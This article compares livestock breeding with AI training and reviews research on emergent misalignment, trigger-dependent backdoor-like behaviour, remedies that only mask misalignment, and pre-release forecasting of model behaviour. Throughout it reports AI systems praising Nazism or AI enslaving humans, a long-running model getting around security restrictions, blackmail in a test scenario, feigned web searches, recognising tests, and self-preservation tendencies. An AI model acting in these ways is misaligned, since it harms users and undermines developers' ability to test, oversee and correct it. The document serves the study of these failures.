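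The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. Some praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

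A copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and a similar check removed incoherent answers, so the rates mostly count coherent answers with harmful content. The fine-tuned models usually refused openly harmful requests, unlike models fine-tuned to comply with them.

Because fine-tuning changes the weights, comparing the original model with the fine-tuned one is like comparing two genotypes. The closest match in breeding is a correlated response, where selecting for one trait also changes another, like the possible loss of boldness in German shepherds bred for looks. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the code matters, not just the code.

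*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and finds that fine-tuned models with the same rate of misaligned answers on the eight standard questions can have different profiles across those behaviours. A developer who looked only at the standard rate would miss this variation among models.

### Misalignment that needs a trigger

The format of a question also affects misalignment. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked for the answer as a text string in Python code. Some models that had shown no emergent misalignment on the plain questions did show it in this format. The researchers also fine-tuned models on number sequences that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Those models showed the most misalignment when the questions were formatted like the training data.

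Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes some experiments of this kind in which 97% of the training examples were harmless and only the harmful 3% had the trigger, so the model could have learned the trigger from the contrast between harmless and harmful examples.

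To test this, the same study (2026) fine-tuned models from three families only on harmful advice, with every prompt asking for the answer inside a pair of tags. For models trained on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate was 12.2 to 22.8% when the test questions asked for the tags and 0.0 to 1.0% when they did not. Models can therefore learn a trigger without harmless examples for contrast. Each model's two rates are points on its own reaction norm, so the difference between them is not evidence of cryptic variation.

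### Remedies that hide the problem

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports Minder and colleagues' objection that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for a model's full training, because real training data would include many harmless examples. Betley and colleagues also cite a study in which emergent misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. Mixing in harmless data therefore looked like a remedy.

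In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy and two others. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when they told it that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when they changed this to a fishing trip. The model was as truthful as the original on a standard test, so the harmful answers did not come from a general loss of ability.

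In a larger experiment, they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models on the eight questions, with and without an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Test | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | Up to 90% | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
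| With the code-like instruction | 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the code-like instruction | 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the code-like instruction. Some misalignment appeared even at 5%. Asking more ordinary questions would not have revealed the problem. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 tries, its true rate on those questions is probably below 0.4%, but its rate under the code-like instruction could still be 20%.

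These results also include a hidden difference between models, similar to cryptic variation. The original GPT-4o and the version fine-tuned on the mixture behave almost alike on the plain questions, but only the fine-tuned version gives misaligned answers when the format resembles its training data.

Another remedy is to continue training on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained the insecure-code models on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the plain questions, but was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, with the code-like instruction. That is only about ten answers in 2,400, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the mixtures. The result suggests that a little of the earlier disposition remained after the later training but was mostly unused, somewhat like burrowing in caged rats.

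Retraining can also fail in models that have no hidden trigger. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions and then on the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 in the original models to 0.71 after training on wrong answers, then fell only to 0.43 after training on correct ones. The largest model recovered best, with its score falling from 0.80 to 0.18.

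These scores exaggerate everyday harm because the prompts were meant to provoke bad answers and only the worst of ten answers counted. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness largely followed their behaviour. But after the models were retrained on trivia, their average self-rating was 0.14 while their measured harmfulness was still 0.43, so a developer who relied on the self-rating would have underestimated the remaining harm.

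### Reframing bad examples

The third remedy changes the prompts in the training data so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues revisited the models trained to write insecure code for users who wanted it for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but the rate was 7.1% when the researchers added a sentence about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests, so the added sentence alone does not explain the result. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, so the effect may depend heavily on the model.

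In inoculation prompting, developers add a fixed instruction that requests the bad behaviour, or makes it more plausible, to the bad training examples, hoping that the model will then behave well without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data containing 90 personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Each question also requested an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked to use that format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated such answers in nine of ten models.

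When the researchers used the same instruction in testing, almost every answer named Hitler. Some did so even when the instruction said never to adopt an unexpected character. The models seem to have responded more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning.

The nine models differed only in their random seeds, but when given the harmless instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never gave Hitler's name and others gave it in up to 90% of answers. Each model's change between prompts is its reaction norm. The spread among the nine is the closest match in these studies to cryptic genetic variation, because the models had looked nearly alike without the instruction.

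Training a model on answers it generated itself reduced the problem in some cases. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers from either its own examples or another model's. When the researchers repeated the training instruction, misalignment on the eight questions was 11.6% after training on its own examples and 21.6% after training on the other model's. The approach did not substantially help one of the other models they tried. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect but did not remove it.

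Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, but still consider the remedies useful because they often lower the overall rate of misalignment. Their results show that a clean score on the usual questions does not prove that a remedy worked.

### Accidental cues in ordinary training data

A model can also learn unintended triggers from data that contains no harmful examples. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how accidental patterns in these datasets affect Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public.

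About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples taught it to reject false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. When asked in the same way about Benjamin Franklin, the model wrongly denied that he had invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues then trained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims. Both changes made the models deny fewer true facts. This is good evidence that the examples caused the error and that developers can correct it.

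Lost competence and misplaced behaviour are harder to tell apart in another case. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. Many of the dataset's answers used an algebra program that Tülu 3 could not run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other problems without changing their content, the model used the program's commands 50% more often and invented the results, and its accuracy fell. A tester who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model was worse at mathematics, although part of the drop came from a habit that LaTeX triggered.

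Each of these results describes one model's reaction norm. Murray and colleagues also compared two models, Tülu 3 and Qwen2, on the same 1,500 reasoning questions, once in their original style and once in a style from Tülu 3's training data. The change in style made Tülu 3's answers 70% shorter and lowered its accuracy by 14%, but it hardly affected Qwen2. The two models' reaction norms therefore differ, which is the direct counterpart of genotype-by-environment interaction.

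Commercial models showed similar faults. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues used an automated search to find more such prompts for six commercial models from late 2025. For four of them, all 75 prompts the search produced led the model to refuse a harmless request. The share was 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Opus 4.5.

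The search looked for prompts that would cause failures, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. They also don't allow a fair ranking of the models, because the search found different prompts for each one, as if a breeder had compared bulls whose daughters lived on different farms. But most of the faults the researchers rechecked were not flukes, since they usually still appeared in tens of percent of answers after the researchers reworded the prompts.

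### Distance from the training data

If misalignment depends on how closely a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data, researchers should be able to predict where it will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, did this with measurements from the model before fine-tuning. They ran it on a prompt and recorded its internal activity partway through the layers as a list of numbers. They did the same for the fine-tuning prompts and averaged the results. If θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space, then

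distance = 1 − cos θ

A distance of 0 means that the two point the same way, and 1 means that they are at right angles.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and harmful fine-tuning dataset on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Another model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 100. The farther a prompt was from the fine-tuning data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

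The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues calculated it after averaging the scores of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the random variation. They also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, though it appeared in many layers. The scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.60).

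How open-ended a prompt is may also matter, since a request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request to translate a sentence. For the three datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, the more open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so open-endedness could partly explain why harm declined with distance. For insecure code, however, harm still declined with distance even though open-ended prompts were not markedly closer to the training data.

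The result amounts to a reaction norm with a prompt's distance from the training data on the horizontal axis. Fine-tuning turned a nearly flat line into a sloping one. The line summarizes broad differences between prompts well, but not the effects of small changes in wording. When the researchers added a few random word fragments to the eight standard questions, harm scores had an average spread of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance did not reliably predict these changes. A direction that the researchers fitted to the models' internal activity predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. A developer who tests a single wording may therefore get a misleading result, even for a prompt close to the training data.

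Li, Dai and colleagues use their results to dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives the model a generally evil persona. Evidence for a persona comes from models' internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links the effect to patterns in this activity, one of which Betley and colleagues describe as a "toxic persona". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of data draws on a shared pattern that was present before fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

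However, Li, Dai and colleagues found no consistent effect of distance in models that were only instructed to be evil. The correlation averaged −0.08 over four models but was −0.66 in one of them, about the same as after fine-tuning. A stronger objection comes from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the internal direction associated with its own misalignment reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

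The two views may be partly compatible. If fine-tuning strengthens an existing persona and prompts similar to the training data bring it out, harm would also decline as prompts become less like that data. But this would not explain why different datasets seem to produce different internal directions.

### Skills that carry over further than refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that disposition might also weaken on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* by changing the written form of requests while keeping their meaning. They then compared how well models did ordinary tasks in the changed form with how often the models gave harmful answers.

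Most models first had to learn to use the new form, so the researchers fine-tuned five of them on examples written in it, about a tenth of which were harmful. The table shows average scores over three runs, and each test had 100 questions.

| Fine-tuned model | Mathematics, ordinary form | Mathematics, changed form | Harmful answers, ordinary form | Harmful answers, changed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
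| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 88% | 13% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| Gemma 7B | 55% | 55% | 19% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 5% | 4% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 54% | 80% | 78% |

Four of the five models did mathematics about as well in the changed form as in the ordinary one, but three of those four gave harmful answers far more often. The fourth, Mistral, did not, probably because it already gave them so often in the ordinary form. Qwen2.5 lost most of its ability in mathematics but kept more of its ability on two other tests.

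Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on all the tasks in the changed form and gave no harmful answers. Its perfect safety score probably isn't evidence about its disposition, since it could not do anything useful in that form. Testers therefore need to measure competence and harm together, or they may mistake a model that can't answer for one that is unwilling to.

The table is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning data included harmful examples, which could have taught the models to answer harmful requests in the new form. Li, Sovrano and colleagues report that the gap can also appear after fine-tuning on only harmless examples. They found a similar pattern when they put examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 2.3% to 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, whose performance on ordinary tasks fell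 only slightly.

Each comparison between the two forms uses one set of weights, so it describes a single model's reaction norms, one for skill and one for harmful answers. Differences between models correspond to variation among genotypes. Gemini's rate of harmful answers rose by 41 points and Claude's by 12, although both were close to zero in the ordinary form. Each test had only 100 questions, so small differences could be due to chance, but these are too large for chance to explain. Because the changes in form were artificial, the results are weaker evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter the problem.

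OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for long periods got around security restrictions during limited internal use. The company's tests before deployment had not predicted this, and it paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped at such restrictions, so the case involves both a change in one model's behavior between testing and use and a difference between models that appeared only when a restriction blocked them.

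## Training and testing AI for conditions it has not met

To avoid surprises like the one OpenAI had with its long-running model, developers can train a model in more varied conditions or test it in conditions closer to real use. They can also try to forecast its behaviour from other evidence, such as how similar models behaved.

### Training across several environments

A breeder who wants cows suited to many kinds of farm rates bulls on an index of how their daughters perform on several of those kinds of farm. AI developers can likewise collect training data from several environments, which may differ in place, time or experimental conditions. The simplest method is to pool all the data and train the model to minimize its average error.

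Pooling data from several training environments fails if a misleading cue works in all of them. In a standard test, a model sorts pictures of handwritten digits into low and high numbers. Researchers deliberately record a quarter of the answers wrongly, so a model that relies only on shape can't score above 75%. They then colour the digits so that colour matches the recorded answer in 90% of pictures in one training environment and 80% in another, which makes colour the better guide in both. In the test environment, colour matches the recorded answer in only 10% of pictures.

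Some methods are designed to learn features that stay reliable across environments, the best known being invariant risk minimization. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) explains that this method looks for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every environment. How much weight the classifier should give colour differs between the two training environments, but how much it should give shape does not, so the method should favour shape.

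In practice, invariant risk minimization hardly helped. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.1% accuracy in the third environment after pooled training and 21.5% with invariant risk minimization. Twelve other existing methods scored between 20.3% and 27.6%, all far below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's own new method reached 59.9%. This is a large improvement, but the test had one obvious shortcut, and the method's inventors ran the comparison themselves.

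In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets. Training on data pooled from the training environments, when carefully tuned, did as well as the methods designed for new environments. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A researcher who picks the settings that score best in the new environment is using information that a developer would not have before release.

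*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of pooling a "persistent puzzle" and cites a 2025 study in which an improved version of pooling beat all recent methods on the same tests. The tests may be part of the explanation, since most lack shifts that penalize shortcuts. But nearly all the methods also failed on the coloured digits, which do have such shifts.

No stable rule will work if the right answer depends on the environment, as when a shop shortens its returns period. For such cases, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* recommends giving the model information about which environment it is in. Pooling data from many environments is a sensible default, but these comparisons give little reason to expect it to protect against a cue that misleads the model only in environments absent from the training data.

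### Safety training that carries over

Some kinds of harmful request are rare in a language model's training data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that trains a model in stages. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. In that category, the share of harmful answers fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. The test prompts differed enough from the training prompts that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. But training included some examples of the category, so this was an easier test than one using a category absent from training.

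Training on cases that closely resemble a test can improve the score without improving the model much elsewhere. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training on prompts very similar to a test in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Blackmail became much rarer, but the model did no better on a held-out alignment assessment. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

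Other training carried over better. Anthropic trained Claude on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This training improved alignment even though the material looked nothing like the tests. Teaching Claude to explain the reasons for good behaviour also worked better than demonstrations alone. The company also found that training on a broad set of safety-relevant environments helped, an approach closer to the breeder's index.

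OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on models given midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, on documents that portrayed either aligned or misaligned AI. The choice of documents affected behaviour on questions close to the training data, but the effect faded as the tests became less like that data. In ordinary chat, both kinds of document led to similar alignment, which was, somewhat oddly, higher than that of a model with no midtraining. When the models acted as agents, neither kind made a difference.

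OpenAI had more success with reinforcement learning that rewards beneficial traits. It reports that the improvement extended to seemingly unrelated behaviour, and that adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning were less able to push the models towards harm. The difference from the midtraining results may be due to the type of training, the data or the tests. All of these are companies' reports on their own models, and a good result on a held-out test is direct evidence only about conditions like those in that test.

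### Simulating deployment

A breeder can test a bull's daughters on farms like those where his later daughters will live. OpenAI tested a new model in a similar way before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next response. Another model checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share with each kind as a forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was released, they applied the same checks to its real conversations.

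They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model came out. The table shows the rates of four kinds of misbehaviour per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
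|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

In the first three rows, where the rate changed a good deal, the forecast was closer to the outcome than the old model's rate was. For harassment, where the rate changed little, a forecast of no change would have been better. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation beat a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Overall, it was no better than a forecast of no change on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

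Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the nine kinds of disallowed content, the published figures give a correlation of 0.92 between the forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the outcomes. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts, without any simulation, would have given 0.88.

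The simulation was more useful for predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. Where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). In three of its six misses, the older test drew no unsafe answers from either model and so gave no prediction.

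The worst forecast was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the simulation's software and the real product's. With a perfect copy of the product's software, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testers who use realistic requests can therefore still make badly wrong forecasts if the model's environment differs from the one in real use.

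Real conversations are also useful because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge records of its own behaviour, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Old public conversations are therefore of some use to independent auditors, but recent private ones are clearly better.

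Agents that edit files and send requests over the internet are harder to simulate, because letting an untested model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a second model make up the results of the agent's actions, and gave it the original code and records of earlier actions. A third model, asked which of two records was real, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could not tell them apart. When the second model did not have the code and earlier records, the third chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but weaker evidence that forecasts for a new agent will be right.

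Deployment simulation covers only the kinds of conversation that users have already had. If a new model can use a new tool, old conversations will contain few requests that involve it. Simulation can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Developers could look for such failures by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling, but they would still need other tests for dangers that past conversations could not reveal.

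### Forecasting one behaviour from another

Breeders rate a young bull from his DNA, using records of other animals, before he has any daughters. Developers would like to predict a model's behaviour in a similar way, from measurements on other behaviours or other models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice about one subject and measured how often they gave bad advice about another. They found that the two rates roughly follow

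Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate of bad answers on the training subject and p_out is the rate on the other subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of subjects. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.7, a model that gives bad medical advice half the time would give bad advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If its rate of bad medical advice rose to 84%, its rate for home repairs would rise to 58%.

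The same line fitted different models well. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). There were exceptions. Among models trained on bad advice about extreme sports and tested on medical questions, one had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

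Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it gave bad advice less often on the new subject only if it also learned less on the old one. Updating only the last three layers of the network lowered the slope for unsafe advice, but not for sycophancy. A developer could use this to limit how far an unwanted habit spreads. But drawing the line requires measuring several models on both subjects, so the method can be used to predict how a new model will behave, but not what will happen on a subject where no model has been tested.

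### Forecasting across 24 traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked how strengthening one trait affects others. They studied 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and risk-taking, in Nemotron-3-Super-120B and two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, one from before its developers trained it as an assistant and one from after.

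The researchers strengthened each trait in up to four ways. They instructed the model to show it, put eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 examples, or used reinforcement learning with a score for the trait as the reward. They then measured the other 23 traits, which changed on average about a quarter as much as the target trait.

The table shows how well different kinds of evidence predicted the side effects of fine-tuning.

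| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other models on the same data | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
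| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 |

If the side effects follow a bell curve, a forecast with a rank correlation of 0.71 puts about 24% of pairs of side effects in the wrong order, compared with 38% at a correlation of 0.35 and 50% for guessing. Running the same training on another model is therefore much more informative than asking a capable model what will happen. It also costs more, and the developer needs another model on which it can afford to run the experiment.

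Some side effects of fine-tuning would be hard to guess. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient strengthened its tendency towards self-preservation. A developer also could not reliably predict how much fine-tuning on trait A would change trait B from how much fine-tuning on B changed A, because the correlation between the two effects was only 0.18.

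The third row of the table shows that much of the change had little to do with the trait the researchers were trying to strengthen. Hunter and colleagues call this shared change drift, although unlike genetic drift it has a consistent direction. After fine-tuning, the assistant version of Qwen3.5-9B tended to refuse fewer harmful requests and show less concern for the user. Across the 24 traits, its drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base version and the assistant. Further training on almost anything seems to have undone part of what made the model an assistant, somewhat as life in the wild undoes some effects of domestication.

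The study ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so it can't show how much the results depend on the random seed. One model scored all the answers, though a second largely agreed with it on a sample. The training examples for one trait may also have shown others, as when an example of cooperation also shows obedience. Other models trained on the same examples would pick up those traits too, so the 0.71 may be too high for a developer who has only a description of the trait and writes new examples.

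### Reading the training data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict problems caused by fine-tuning before the training is done. They wrote over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would clearly increase a particular fault, such as deception. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. The hardest part of the test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecaster had not seen.

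Their forecaster has an AI model read the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combines those ratings with how often the fault has appeared after other training runs and how prone the model was to it before training. Given one case where the fault increased and one where it did not, the forecaster rated the first as riskier 80% of the time. Leading models that answered the questions directly were right 48% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

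When the researchers balanced the two outcomes, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time, which is clearly better than chance. But the fault increased in only about 22% of the original test cases. At that rate, if the forecaster is equally accurate for both outcomes, only about 39% of its warnings would be correct.

Unlike the other methods, this forecaster can be used when both the model and the dataset are new. However, it covers only the 16 faults on its list. Every dataset had about 1,000 examples and was used for ordinary fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning or much larger datasets. Chen and colleagues also measured faults with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in a long conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the retrained models usually gave fewer bad answers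 to multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

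## Where the comparison between breeding and AI training holds and fails

The table matches the main parts of breeding to their counterparts in AI training.

| Breeding | AI training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | A model's weights | Developers can copy weights exactly, but a cow passes on only a random half of her genes |
| Environment | Inputs, including instructions and tools | A cow's surroundings shape her body for life, while a prompt leaves the weights unchanged |
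| Selection | Training, and the choice among finished models | Training changes a model directly and needs no variants to choose from |
| Population | A set of training runs | Runs do not interbreed, and developers usually train very few |

Developers choose among finished models much as breeders choose among bulls, and here the breeders' arithmetic fits closely. Suppose a developer trains ten runs of one recipe and releases the one with the highest test score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in testing. Its expected advantage in use is

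1.54 × r × σ

where r is the correlation across runs between scores in testing and in use, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores in use. This is the formula for indirect selection again. If σ is 3 points, the developer gains 4.2 points when r is 0.9 and only 0.5 points when r is 0.1.

The arithmetic of selective breeding does not apply to training itself. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It can improve a single model without comparing it to others, whereas a breeder cannot improve a herd by selection if every cow has the same breeding value. Heritability and selection intensity therefore have no clear meaning within one training run.

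### The argument in four premises

The worry that breeding and AI training share rests on four premises:

1. Selection or training acts only on behaviour in the conditions where it takes place.
2. Many different genotypes, or sets of weights, produce the wanted behaviour in those conditions.
3. Some of them behave differently in other conditions.
4. The conditions of use differ from those of selection or training.

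Good behaviour under selection therefore does not guarantee good behaviour in use. To show that failure is likely, we would also need to know which genotypes or weights breeding or training tends to produce, and how much the new conditions affect the trait in question.

Selection acts only on behaviour in the environment where it takes place, almost by definition, but people can change that environment. A breeder who adds daughters kept on pasture to a barn test is then selecting for performance on pasture too. Developers can do the same much faster by testing a model, finding a fault and training it again. The test then becomes part of the training conditions and is less informative about the model's behaviour in other conditions, as Anthropic found when it trained a model on near copies of its blackmail test.

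There is strong evidence that many genotypes or weights can produce the same behaviour. Worm strains formed identical organs with different signalling, and a hundred training runs of BERT produced models with almost the same score. But the number of possible solutions matters less than it seems, because neither breeding nor training picks among them at random. The argument can also hold without the premise that many solutions exist. If every training run produces an agent that heads for the right-hand end of a game level instead of the coin, they will all behave alike and all fail when the coin moves.

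Whether the candidates diverge elsewhere depends on the trait and the conditions. South African bulls ranked in nearly the same order on pasture for milk, but not for age at first calving. Image classifiers that performed almost equally well diverged on pixelated photographs but hardly at all on photographs with altered brightness. GPT-4o and a version fine-tuned partly on insecure code behaved almost alike except on questions with a code-like format.

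Conditions of use almost always differ from those of selection, but the visible size of the difference does not reliably predict its effect. South African cows gave much less milk on pasture, yet the ranking of their sires changed little, while a minor software mismatch seems to have made OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking inaccurate.

### Which of the adequate solutions a process finds

When many solutions do equally well in training, performance in new environments depends largely on which ones the process tends to reach. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, applies recent machine-learning theory to this question in biology. He treats natural selection as a learning algorithm. The connections through which genes regulate one another are its parameters, past environments are its training data, and new environments are the test. Different sets of connections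 may produce the same phenotype in every past environment but diverge in a new one, much as the BERT runs did.

Frank starts from a pattern known as double descent. As a model gets more adjustable parameters, its error on new data first falls. The error then rises, because a model with just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly must also fit the noise. With many more parameters, the error falls again.

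Frank draws on three explanations for this second fall. Simple solutions take up more of the space of possible settings, so training is more likely to reach one. Spare parameters help a system separate real patterns from noise. They also spread the system's errors over many small mismatches instead of concentrating them where past conditions varied little. On this account, a small system exposed to varied feed but steady temperatures would be especially vulnerable to a heat wave.

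Frank predicts from this theory that organisms with more complex gene regulation should generalize better, so yeast should do better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single-celled ones. He also predicts that older regulatory circuits should cope with a wider range of conditions than recent ones. The article contains no new data to test these predictions.

The machine-learning findings behind the theory are firmer, but researchers disagree about what they mean. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a linear model as well as in a neural network, so the pattern is not unique to modern AI. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) reports the criticism that the pattern may be an artefact of plotting several kinds of complexity on one axis.

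Most of the evidence that larger systems generalize better comes from new data of the same kind as the training data. The simplest solution may also be the wrong one, as when a system relies on colour in the test with coloured digits.

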